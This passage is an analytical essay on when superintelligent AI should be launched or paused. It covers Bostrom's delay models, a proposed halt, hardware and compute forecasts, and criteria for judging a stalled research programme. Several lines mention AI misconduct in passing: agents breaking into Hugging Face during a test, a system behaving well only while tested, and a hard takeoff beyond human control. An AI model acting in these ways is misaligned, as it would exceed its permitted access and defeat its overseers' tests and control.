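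Many of these delays are probably too short, because they assume a death rate of 2.5 per cent, which is too high for the near future. In a population of 8.2 billion, that rate implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today have decades left to live. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eleven years at the actual death rate of about 0.76 per cent, compared with eight months at 2.5 per cent. The true best wait would be slightly shorter than eleven years, since the death rate will rise as today's population ages.

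The results also depend on what people want. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the basic model gives no delay. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year of the future, the best delay becomes 29 years, because the long life after a launch is worth less to them. If they also expect that life to be twice as good as the present one, the best delay returns to zero. If they dislike gambling with the years they already have, to the degree that health economists typically find, the best delay is 4.4 years.

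### When to pause, and for whom

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one version of his model, they reduce the risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first few months, 25 per cent for another year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. If such a system existed today, the best pause would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80 per cent.

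On these assumptions it can be better to hurry first and pause later, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that AGI is ten years away, research meanwhile lowers a 20 per cent risk by 5 per cent a year, and somebody could bring AGI forward at will. That person would do best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching it 8.7 years early.

The advice depends on rates that he assumed rather than measured. If researchers could make equally good progress on weaker systems, they would have less reason to hurry towards a dangerous one. He also assumes that a system cannot cause a catastrophe until somebody launches it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a pause between building a superintelligence and launching it might be the most dangerous period.

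People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should usually prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are young and comfortable. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore wait less. Someone who thinks that a full life lasts about seventy years would wait longer, because the old have already had theirs and the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks great age seems unattractive only because it now brings illness and loneliness. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

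### Why future generations change the answer

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the paper's reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that they would probably have gone extinct. Bostrom told another critic that he did not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more complex ethics.

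In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the stars of our local supercluster could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Extinction would be a far greater loss because it would lose all of those lives, whereas even a delay of ten million years would use up less than 1 per cent of the billions of years that galaxies last. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

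An example shows why the two papers lead to different advice. Suppose that waiting ten years would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, that civilisation would last a billion years if it survived the launch, and that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, as in the 2026 model.

| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the launch succeeds | 80% | 90% |
| People alive today who live to see it | 100% | 78% |
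| People alive today who can expect to benefit | 80% | 70% |
| Expected length of civilisation | 800 million years | 900 million years |

If more people would die during a ten-year wait than the safer launch would save, waiting is a mistake for people alive today. It is still worthwhile when counting everyone who might ever live, because ten years is negligible compared with another 100 million years. At a more realistic death rate of about 8 per cent over the ten years, 83 per cent of people alive today could expect to benefit, and waiting would be better on both views.

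Bostrom's two papers are compatible. In 2003 he already wrote that someone who counts only existing people would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe. He planned to include future generations in the 2026 paper too, but left that analysis for later work that he said might never get done.

Counting future generations does not justify waiting for millions of years in practice, since a nuclear war or a pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs these dangers against the risk from superintelligence. On this approach, people should launch once another year of safety research would reduce the risk from superintelligence by no more than the risk that the other dangers add in that year. If those dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, a successful launch removed them, and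 the risk from superintelligence started at 20 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be 29 years. The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, but the resulting wait is closer than millions of years to the delays that treaty drafters have in mind.

### Using a long halt to make people more intelligent

Even someone who cares only about people alive today could support a halt of several decades if the present risk is high enough. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it soon. For a 99 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 35.5 years.

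Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not expect ordinary research to make good use of the time gained by a delay. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that scientists rely too much on trial and error, whereas the first superintelligence has to be safe on the first attempt. They also expect researchers who study today's language models to learn how to build more efficient AI long before they learn how to make it safe, so more research could increase the danger.

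Yudkowsky and Soares propose using biotechnology, possibly including genetic engineering, to produce researchers far more intelligent than anyone alive. Such researchers would, for example, never predict that an engineering project would finish on time and within budget unless it was going to. Yudkowsky and Soares hope these researchers would also know whether a design for a superintelligence was safe before anyone switched it on. They prefer this plan to the alternatives because the technology is beginning to appear and does not itself seriously endanger the world.

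The plan would be slow if it depended on changing embryos. A child born in 2030 would be 25 in 2055, and perhaps just starting a research career. If a 25-year halt reduced the risk from 95 to 5 per cent, then with Bostrom's death rate only 54 per cent of people alive today would survive the halt, but 51 per cent could expect to benefit from the launch, compared with 5 per cent if it happened now. The halt would benefit people alive today as long as the current risk was above about 49 per cent. At 20 per cent, they would lose more than they gained. Yudkowsky and Soares do not estimate how much the risk would fall if researchers were more intelligent, and the case for the plan depends heavily on that figure.

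Better medicine would also make a halt less harmful. If treatments for ageing arrived without superintelligence, people could wait for a safer launch and still expect to live to see it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at a 50 per cent risk grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls as far as a successful superintelligence would lower it. For people who discount the future less, it grows to almost 15 years.

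In 2001 Yudkowsky argued against Bill Joy that slowing down would raise the total risk. He had assumed that going ahead carried a 20 per cent risk, but after he changed his mind about AI safety in late 2002, that figure looked far too low. If the risk is close to 100 per cent, the same comparison favours a halt even if the halt is unlikely to succeed.

### A plan for the case in which restraint fails

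In *Wisdom at the Brink*, the historian Michael Bess (2018) thinks people should not build superintelligent machines until they can show that the machines are reliably stable and obedient. But he doubts that people will hold back, so he also considers a "Plan B" for living with such machines.

Much depends on how quickly the machines improve. In a *hard takeoff*, a machine redesigns itself so fast that people can no longer stop it. Bess's only plan for this is to prevent it, since nobody can know beforehand what the machine would do. In a *soft takeoff*, progress is slower and the machines remain under human control. Bess thinks governments and companies could make a soft takeoff more likely by putting safety before power when they fund AI research.

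A soft takeoff would not settle who controls the machines. A single company or government might use them to suppress every rival and rule the world. Bess fears that nobody could overthrow a cruel ruler who had machines to watch everyone. The ruler might instead be decent, and Bess points out that the United States did not use its monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949 to build a world empire. But even a decent ruler might never hold an election.

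If several countries had such machines, competition could bring back the danger of a hard takeoff. Bess observes that a country gains little by going from 5,000 nuclear warheads to 20,000, whereas each improvement in AI would bring more power, so no country would have a natural place to stop. He would prefer that all of humanity own the machines and the United Nations govern them. In his fictional sketch of the year 2119, a UN agency uses obedient machines to catch people who are secretly building uncontrolled ones.

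This preferred outcome is hard to reach once an attempt at restraint has failed. Governments that could not agree to wait would have to agree to share the most powerful technology ever built. They would also need machines that obey them, which is what many supporters of delay want the extra time to achieve. Plan B is therefore more useful for working out how to share power after a successful launch than for protecting against a bad one.

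### Objections to the value of delay

Safety researchers might waste the time a delay gives them. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Badly designed rules could also keep safety staff busy with paperwork. He therefore favours a pause near the end of development, ideally one in which a leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, less than the 1.3-year pause in several of his scenarios. A longer pause would need an agreement, and governments would have to prepare inspections before knowing exactly when to use them. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

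A pause could also depend on test results instead of a date. In Bostrom's model, a system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its current risk, and developers wait longer after each failure. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 in another. Developers wait less if the system is already safe enough and longer if it is dangerous. This advantage would disappear if the system behaved well only during tests, or if its owners ignored the results.

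Another objection is that those who enforce a delay may never give up their power. Bostrom fears that strict controls could push society towards totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security would move AI work into secret military projects. Officials might also keep postponing the launch. Each new group would have its own reasons to wait if its members were neither old nor ill.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a ban should not last forever, and that a permanent one would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". But their intentions would not bind later governments. A treaty that expired unless its members renewed it would be harder to prolong by habit, but one angry government could end it too soon. Going ahead with superintelligence could also entrench someone in power. The world ruler Bess describes would control obedient superintelligent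 machines, and would probably be harder to remove than an inspection agency would be to abolish.

The last objection is that a delay would help less careful developers. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece against the Statement on Superintelligence, predicts that a Western ban would move research to China, North Korea and criminal groups. It concludes that only a good superintelligence can protect people from a bad one. The prediction, like Vinge's argument from competition, is a much weaker objection to a treaty that includes China and controls the supply of chips. The conclusion holds only if somebody can build a good superintelligence in time, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

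Even a treaty with China could collapse, and both countries might then race with better chips and less trust. As in Yudkowsky's 2001 calculations, a delay lowers the overall risk only if it is likely enough to end well. For a delay to benefit people alive today, that chance must be even higher, to offset the deaths that occur in the meantime.

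## What hardware and physics can say about a stall

If progress toward a thinking machine stopped without anyone choosing a delay, people would have to work out whether the cause was the researchers' method or their computers. The difference matters to funders because faster computers may arrive in a few years, but they won't help a method that cannot succeed.

### The threshold argument

Any approach to AI that can work has a *hardware threshold*, the minimum computing power it needs to succeed. Below it, sound and hopeless approaches both fail, so an observer learns little from a failure. Once computers are far above the threshold, a sound approach should begin to work, so continued failure is evidence that an approach is unsound.

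Backpropagation calculates how much each adjustable number in a neural network contributed to an error. It once seemed to have no future. Bostrom wrote in the late 1990s that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand artificial neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use it to train language models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. They also improved the design of the networks, but nobody could have trained such models on the computers of 1998.

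A small calculation shows how much the hardware matters. Suppose that an observer thinks an approach is as likely to be sound as not, and that a sound approach with enough computing power would succeed within ten years 70 per cent of the time. If *q* is the chance that the computers were powerful enough, then after ten years of failure the chance that the approach is sound is

(1 − 0.7*q*)/(2 − 0.7*q*).

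If the computers were certainly too weak, the chance stays at 50 per cent. If they were as likely as not to be adequate, it falls to 39 per cent, and if they were certainly adequate, it falls to 23 per cent. Even then the researchers might have lacked data or time, so adequate hardware rules out only one explanation for the failure.

The observer also needs to know when computers will reach the threshold. If an approach requires *R* operations a second, the best machine performs *C*, and computing power doubles every *T* years, the wait is

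*t* = *T* × log₂(*R*/*C*).

A machine that is eight times too weak needs three doublings, or four and a half years if each takes eighteen months.

### Estimates from the brain

*R* is the hardest quantity to estimate. The brain is the only thing known to have general intelligence, so many forecasters have tried to estimate how much it computes.

Bostrom calculated an upper estimate of the brain's processing power by assuming 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second along each connection and 5 bits in each signal. These multiply to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. His lower estimate of 10¹⁴, or 1,000 operations a second per neuron, came from Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images and scaled the result up to the whole brain. Bostrom thought the true figure could be far below 10¹⁷, because large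 groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.

Applied to the record of 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second in December 1997, the formula gives these dates.

| Requirement | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | Start of 2004 | Start of 2007 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | Start of 2014 | Start of 2022 |

Bostrom's own dates were up to two years later, with a range of 2015 to 2024 for the upper estimate. Both forecasts proved right. Blue Gene/L had passed the lower estimate by 2005, and in June 2018 the American supercomputer Summit became the first to pass 10¹⁷ on the standard test. Between those two machines, the record speed doubled about every seventeen months. Some of his shorter-term forecasts were less accurate. In August 2000 he expected IBM's Blue Gene to exceed 10¹⁵ around 2005, but Blue Gene/L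 had reached about a quarter of that by then.

His two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, which is about ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years if each doubling takes 18 to 24 months. During that period, which included 2007, a critic who accepts the lower estimate can say that AI has had enough hardware and failed, while a defender who accepts the upper one can say that AI has not yet had enough hardware to be tested.

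The range of estimates widened in 2005, when Bostrom added a postscript describing the Blue Brain project, which aimed to copy a small column of brain tissue in great detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200,000 times the lower estimate. That adds more than seven doublings to the original ten. At eighteen months per doubling, hardware would take about 26 years to go from the lowest estimate to the highest.

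By 2026 computers had passed all of these figures. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of 700,000 H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the site could perform about 7 × 10²⁰, or 35 times the Blue Brain figure. These operations are less precise than those in a supercomputer test, but neurons aren't precise either.

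These estimates cover only running a brain, but a brain also has to learn. A 25-year-old has lived for about 8 × 10⁸ seconds. At Bostrom's rates, their brain has performed between 8 × 10²² and 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, developers already had enough computing power to teach it.

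Bostrom never claimed that hardware would be enough for superintelligence. His "wild guess" in the original paper was that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to copy them. In March 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

### Why a brain comparison does not fix a date

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that nobody can use estimates of this kind to predict when AI will arrive. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can't measure the second well and know almost nothing about the third.

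Yudkowsky compared the method to forecasting AI from electricity use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected AI to arrive when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. He thought they also use computation differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they understand computation less well than energy. He added that if matching a brain's computing power were enough, the supercomputers of the time should have been able to move and see as well as spiders.

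The crossing-time formula shows why the missing knowledge matters. It treats *R* as fixed, but the requirement falls as researchers find better methods. If it halves every *h* years, the wait becomes

*t* = log₂(*R*/*C*)/(1/*T* + 1/*h*).

When hardware doubles every eighteen months, closing a gap of ten doublings takes 15 years if methods don't improve. It takes 7.5 years if better methods also halve the computing required every eighteen months, and less than four if they halve it every six. Forecasters who don't know how fast the requirement falls can get very different dates from the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

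In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that it was unfair to Moravec. The essay's imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. Christiano read the real Moravec as predicting that suitable hardware would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and that AI would transform society between those dates.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the racing model *Racing to the precipice*, defended the attention to hardware. Over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, but the number of researchers by only a few. He argued that hardware therefore accounted for more of the progress than the growth in researchers did, partly because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted this because even a constant number of researchers produces new methods every year.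 She asked whether anyone could match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, by running an older search method on a somewhat larger computer.

Chess gives some support to both. Christiano described tests suggesting that modern methods could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware could have won it for far less than a thousandth of that budget, so hardware contributed more on this measure. But better methods look much more important if the aim is to match the best programs of 2015, because more computing power barely helps old methods reach that level.

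Mark Xu suggested that each method has a range in which extra computing power improves it, and that the gains shrink quickly beyond that range. In his account, a new method often performs about as well as an old one on a small machine but keeps improving on larger machines. If this is right, a programme can stall on ample hardware because its method no longer gains much from extra computing power, and a change of method would restart it.

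Supporters of brain-based estimates also replied that the estimates work better as upper limits than as dates. They argued that once developers have enough computing power to build AI by an inefficient route, somebody has probably found that route or a more efficient one. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows whether the inefficient route works. An observer looking for a stall can accept his answer, because if developers pass the upper limit and still fail, either they used the computing power badly or the route doesn't work. In both cases, more of the same hardware is unlikely to help.

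### What the 2020 anchors got right and wrong

The most detailed estimate of this type was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a *transformative* AI, roughly one that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Since nobody knew the answer, she averaged several guesses drawn from biology, which she called *biological anchors*. Some started from the size of the brain and the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn. The highest counted the computation in every animal's nervous system throughout evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ operations. She then forecast how fast developers would gain computing power and improve their methods. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's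 review *Biological Anchors*.

Astral Codex Ten returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would become cheaper, and she was right to expect fairly smooth progress from larger training runs. But she expected methods to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and their efficiency roughly tripled each year from 2020 to 2025. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, a field where researchers had cut the computation needed to match a 2012 program 44-fold in seven years. She assumed that progress on transformative AI would be slower, but it was faster, probably because researchers had already made the easiest improvements in image recognition.

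This and smaller errors in the same direction made a large difference. Cotra expected the combined effect of more computing power and better methods to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, which left a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude in her forecast. Closing that gap takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but 12 at 10.7-fold. Her published median was later than the 22-year figure implies because her forecast was more complicated than this calculation.

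*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that later forecasters kept her way of estimating the requirement but also accounted for AI helping with AI research. One of them, Tom Davidson, got a median of 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, he got 2030. AGI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows which forecast is closest.

Yudkowsky's record on the report is mixed. He expected AI well before 2050, which now looks more likely than it did, but he thought it would come from a new approach. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that researchers had not switched to one by 2026. He also suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would soon stop bringing improvements. Developers have since changed both the design and the training, so their progress doesn't settle whether he was right.

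At the growth rates since 2020, developers would not reach the computing power in Cotra's central estimate until about 2032. If progress stopped in 2028, a defender of today's approach could reasonably say that it had never had enough computing power. That defence would be much weaker in 2035, unless its supporters had moved to a higher anchor. They could keep raising the requirement for a long time, because the evolutionary anchor is so high. To prevent that, funders would have to agree on the requirement before they see the results.

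### How hardware growth can end

Forecasts based on a crossing time assume that computing power keeps growing. In a talk at the USENIX conference, Vinge (2005) warned against trusting any single projection and described several possible futures instead. Three of them depend on whether exponential growth collapses, levels off or continues.

In the collapse that Vinge called "The Machines Stop", society loses its computers. He did not expect faulty software to cause this as long as people used many different programs. He worried more that almost everything depends on the same kind of semiconductor chip, which an electromagnetic pulse could destroy. He recommended encouraging hobbyists who build devices without semiconductors. AI would also stop in this future, and the loss of computers would explain why without a theory of intelligence.

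In "Legacy Software Forever", hardware levels off. Engineers may run out of ideas for better chips, or programmers may find that they cannot manage software above a certain complexity. Vinge developed the second possibility, in which failing software ends hardware growth, in his 2007 talk. He offered a half-serious rule that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each doubling of hardware would then bring the same small improvement but require twice as many extra chips as the last, until the improvement was no longer worth the price.

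Vinge expected the Singularity if growth continued, and he noted that hardware would have to improve only long enough to produce machines that surpass people.

An observer therefore can't assume that a slowdown in hardware caused a slowdown in AI, since the slowdown in AI may have caused the one in hardware. Recent progress resembles Vinge's logarithmic rule in one respect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that each year its index of model capability rises by a steady 14 points while the computation in the largest training runs grows fivefold. But customers still seem to think each step is worth the price, since Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

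### Physical limits

No amount of spending could overcome a physical limit. Bostrom pointed out that exponential growth must eventually end, because a given volume and amount of energy can hold only so much information. Even if a civilisation spread into space at the speed of light, its volume would grow only with the cube of time, which any exponential curve eventually overtakes. Such limits are far too distant to explain a stall this century.

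Heat sets a nearer limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* here is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

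The real room for improvement is smaller, because one operation erases many bits and a chip that worked very close to the limit would make constant errors. Under the rough assumptions that each operation erases 1,000 bits and that reliable chips need 100 times the minimum energy, efficiency can still improve about 2,400-fold. That is eleven doublings, or 22 years if efficiency doubles every two years. A computer that never erased information could in principle use even less energy, but nobody has built a practical one.

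The brain is also well above the limit. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erased one bit, that would be 67,000 times as many operations as Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, and concluded that engineers could build an equally capable mind with less computation. A commenter, jacob_cannell, disagreed, arguing that chips were approaching the practical limits for computers that erase information and that the brain had at best already reached them. On either view, a brain can think on 20 watts, so the laws of physics cannot explain a permanent failure to reach human-level intelligence.

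Hardware and physical limits could make it impossible to reach superintelligent AI by repeating evolution's search. If each of evolution's 10⁴⁰ operations erased 1,000 bits, repeating them would use about fifty years of the world's present energy supply, even on a perfectly efficient computer at room temperature. With H100s, it would use more than ten million years' supply. If AI required a search on that scale, today's approach would be a dead end however much money was spent on it.

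Chip makers have already met one physical limit that affected the whole industry. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how smaller transistors could also be faster and use less power. If engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in every direction and reduce its voltage by the same factor, it switches 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. Twice as many fit on a chip, so the chip gets no hotter. This pattern, called *Dennard scaling*, ended around 2005. Voltages could not fall much further because transistors had begun to leak current even when off. Processors had been getting faster for decades, but most have since stayed at a few billion cycles a second.

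Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they built more processors that worked side by side. This suited AI, because neural networks do many small calculations at once. Computing power per dollar, the measure Bostrom preferred, kept rising. A few years before AI began to advance quickly, someone who had watched only processor speeds would have concluded that hardware progress was over.

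### What pays for the growth in compute

Since 2020 the computation used in the largest training runs has grown much faster than chips have improved. This table's figures for the leading AI supercomputer come from a study, summarised by Human Progress, of more than 500 such machines. The other figures come from Epoch AI.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest language-model training runs | 5-fold | 5 months |
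| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Cost and power use of the leading AI supercomputer | 2-fold | 12 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 21 months |
| Length of the largest training runs | 1.4-fold | 25 months |

Epoch AI attributes about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips and, since 2018, about a third to longer training runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for better chips. Developers have to pay for extra chips and extra months, so about three-quarters of the growth comes from larger budgets. The study of supercomputers found a similar share. Each year their performance grew 2.5-fold and their cost doubled, so spending accounted for about 76 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

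Better chips also cost more. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but is roughly 200 times as powerful, according to Epoch AI. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance.

Spending on AI computing cannot keep growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion and can draw 1.1 gigawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. If the power use of the largest site doubled every year, in about twelve years it would exceed the world's present electricity supply, and the site's cost would reach the size of the world economy. Developers would run out of investors, power stations or places to build long before then.

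Training runs may reach their maximum useful length sooner. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run can finish behind a shorter one that began after it. If a developer must finish by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *r*, a run of length *L* achieves an amount proportional to *L* × e^(−*rL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. If they improve 3.8-fold a year, the best length is nine months. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months wasteful and expects developers to reach that length by around 2027. Unless developers then bought extra chips to compensate, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. An outsider might mistake this slowdown for the start of a stall, although developers would only have stopped lengthening their runs.

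### What a slowdown would show

If budgets stopped growing and runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. A thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of a little over four. AI progress might then appear to stall even though it had not hit a physical limit and the approach still worked. To judge the approach, an observer would need to know why budgets had stopped growing. Investors who leave after several larger models disappoint them are reacting to evidence about the approach. A recession, an electricity shortage or a legal limit on compute can reduce spending just as much without revealing anything about whether the approach works.

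A slowdown in chip performance per dollar could also have either a physical or a commercial cause, because the price includes the seller's profit. Most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, which charges a relatively high margin. Epoch AI finds that buyers on average get less performance per dollar than the best available chip offers. If performance per dollar stopped improving but each new chip still used less energy per operation, the cause would probably be commercial. If several competing manufacturers failed to reduce that energy while customers kept asking for better chips, a physical limit would be more likely.

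Counting operations alone can also understate progress, because memory and the connections between chips limit many AI tasks more than raw speed does. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its total computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Published records of training runs are becoming less useful too. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known run. At fivefold annual growth, somebody should have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by then. Perhaps nobody had, but companies rarely disclose such figures, so an outsider cannot infer a slowdown from the missing record.

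Hardware would be most informative if it kept improving while AI did not. If budgets grew, chips became cheaper and developers trained models with far more computing power than Cotra's central estimate, yet the results barely changed, a lack of computing power would no longer be a plausible explanation.

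## Criteria for a stalled programme, tried on AI's own history

Funders have to establish that AI has stalled before they can ask why. This is difficult because almost any busy programme produces some new achievement. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed the best-known test. He designed it for scientific theories, but with some changes it also works for engineering.

### Lakatos's test

Lakatos held that a research programme has a *hard core* of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. Suppose a theory predicts that a thread able to hold one pound will break under two, but it holds a two-pound iron weight. A supporter can blame the scales, claim that damp thread is stronger or suspect a hidden magnet in the ceiling. Lakatos used this example in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* to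 show that an ingenious person can always rescue a theory. He therefore did not think one failed prediction was enough to discard a theory, a position he had already argued for in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968).

Lakatos judged a programme by the results of the changes made to rescue it. A programme is *progressive* if its changes predict new facts and observers confirm at least some of them. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain failures afterwards, or if the new predictions keep failing. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it returned on time, after his death. But Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country, and explained only afterwards why it had happened in Russia. Both examples are Lakatos's own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia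 of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) adds that people in a degenerating programme often keep confirming very similar ideas.

At first, Lakatos counted only facts that nobody knew beforehand. His co-author Elie Zahar persuaded him to count a known fact too, as long as nobody had devised the hard core to explain it. Einstein, for example, was working on other problems when he developed his theory of gravity, but it also explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Likewise, a high score on an AI test is only weak evidence of general ability if developers trained their system for that test.

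### How long to wait

Lakatos allowed for long periods without success, since a programme that is far behind may still recover. In 1970 Paul Feyerabend objected that such a standard is of practical use only with a time limit. But if people may wait at all, he asked, "why not wait a little longer?" Any limit might end a programme just before it recovered.

Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to appraise programmes, not telling scientists or funders what to do. People could rationally continue with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures, and everyone had to keep a public record of how the rivals were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them, and considers Feyerabend's objection still unanswered. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) finds that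 Lakatos's rules can justify either leaving a programme or staying, and suggests that they may suit historians better.

Lakatos's own circle provided an example of the danger of dropping a programme too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with explanations based on heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much between generations for heredity to explain the change. A funder who had acted on Urbach's judgment would have dropped the environmental programme before it took the lead.

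Chall (2019), in *Model-Groups as Scientific Research Programmes*, argues that Lakatos's test cannot properly assess a programme still under way. She prefers the philosopher Larry Laudan's approach of judging a programme by how well it is solving problems now. Laudan thought that researchers could reasonably pursue a young programme if it was solving problems quickly, even if an older rival had solved more in total. Funders can get an answer from this approach in time to use it, but they have to decide which problems matter.

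### Programmes that can only wait

Johannes Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category for programmes that make no progress through no fault of their own. He calls a programme *stagnant* if it meets four conditions:

- It has gone so long without experimental success that its own researchers see a problem. The acceptable time varies by field, but Branahl suggests the remaining lifetime of the people who proposed the theory as a cautious estimate.
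- No rival is doing better.
- The obstacle is a limit on equipment, money or human ability, rather than a false theory or a badly posed question.
- The answer matters enough for people to keep investing in the search.

His main example is the search for undiscovered particles. Today's colliders reach energies of about 10⁴ GeV, and a proposed successor costing some $20 billion might reach 10⁵ GeV in about forty years. Some of the hypothetical particles would appear only near 10¹⁵ GeV. The correct theory may already have been written down, but nobody can check it. Testing quantum gravity, which would unite quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, requires even higher energies.

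Branahl excludes programmes aimed at explaining something that needs no explanation. Kepler tried to derive the distances between the planets from nested geometric solids, but those distances are an accident of how the solar system formed, so no instrument could have helped him. Branahl suspects that some current problems in particle physics are of the same kind, so he applies his label only to parts of the field.

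A diagnosis of stagnation is a reason to continue a programme, or to pause it without abandoning the idea, and in AI it would be easy to abuse. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that researchers who are committed to one type of model may blame a shortage of computing power or data when it fails. As with the biological anchors, this excuse is credible only if they stated the requirement beforehand. Branahl's fourth condition also favours popular programmes, because he counts continued funding and large numbers of researchers as signs of importance, and a dead end can have both.

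### Four signs for engineering

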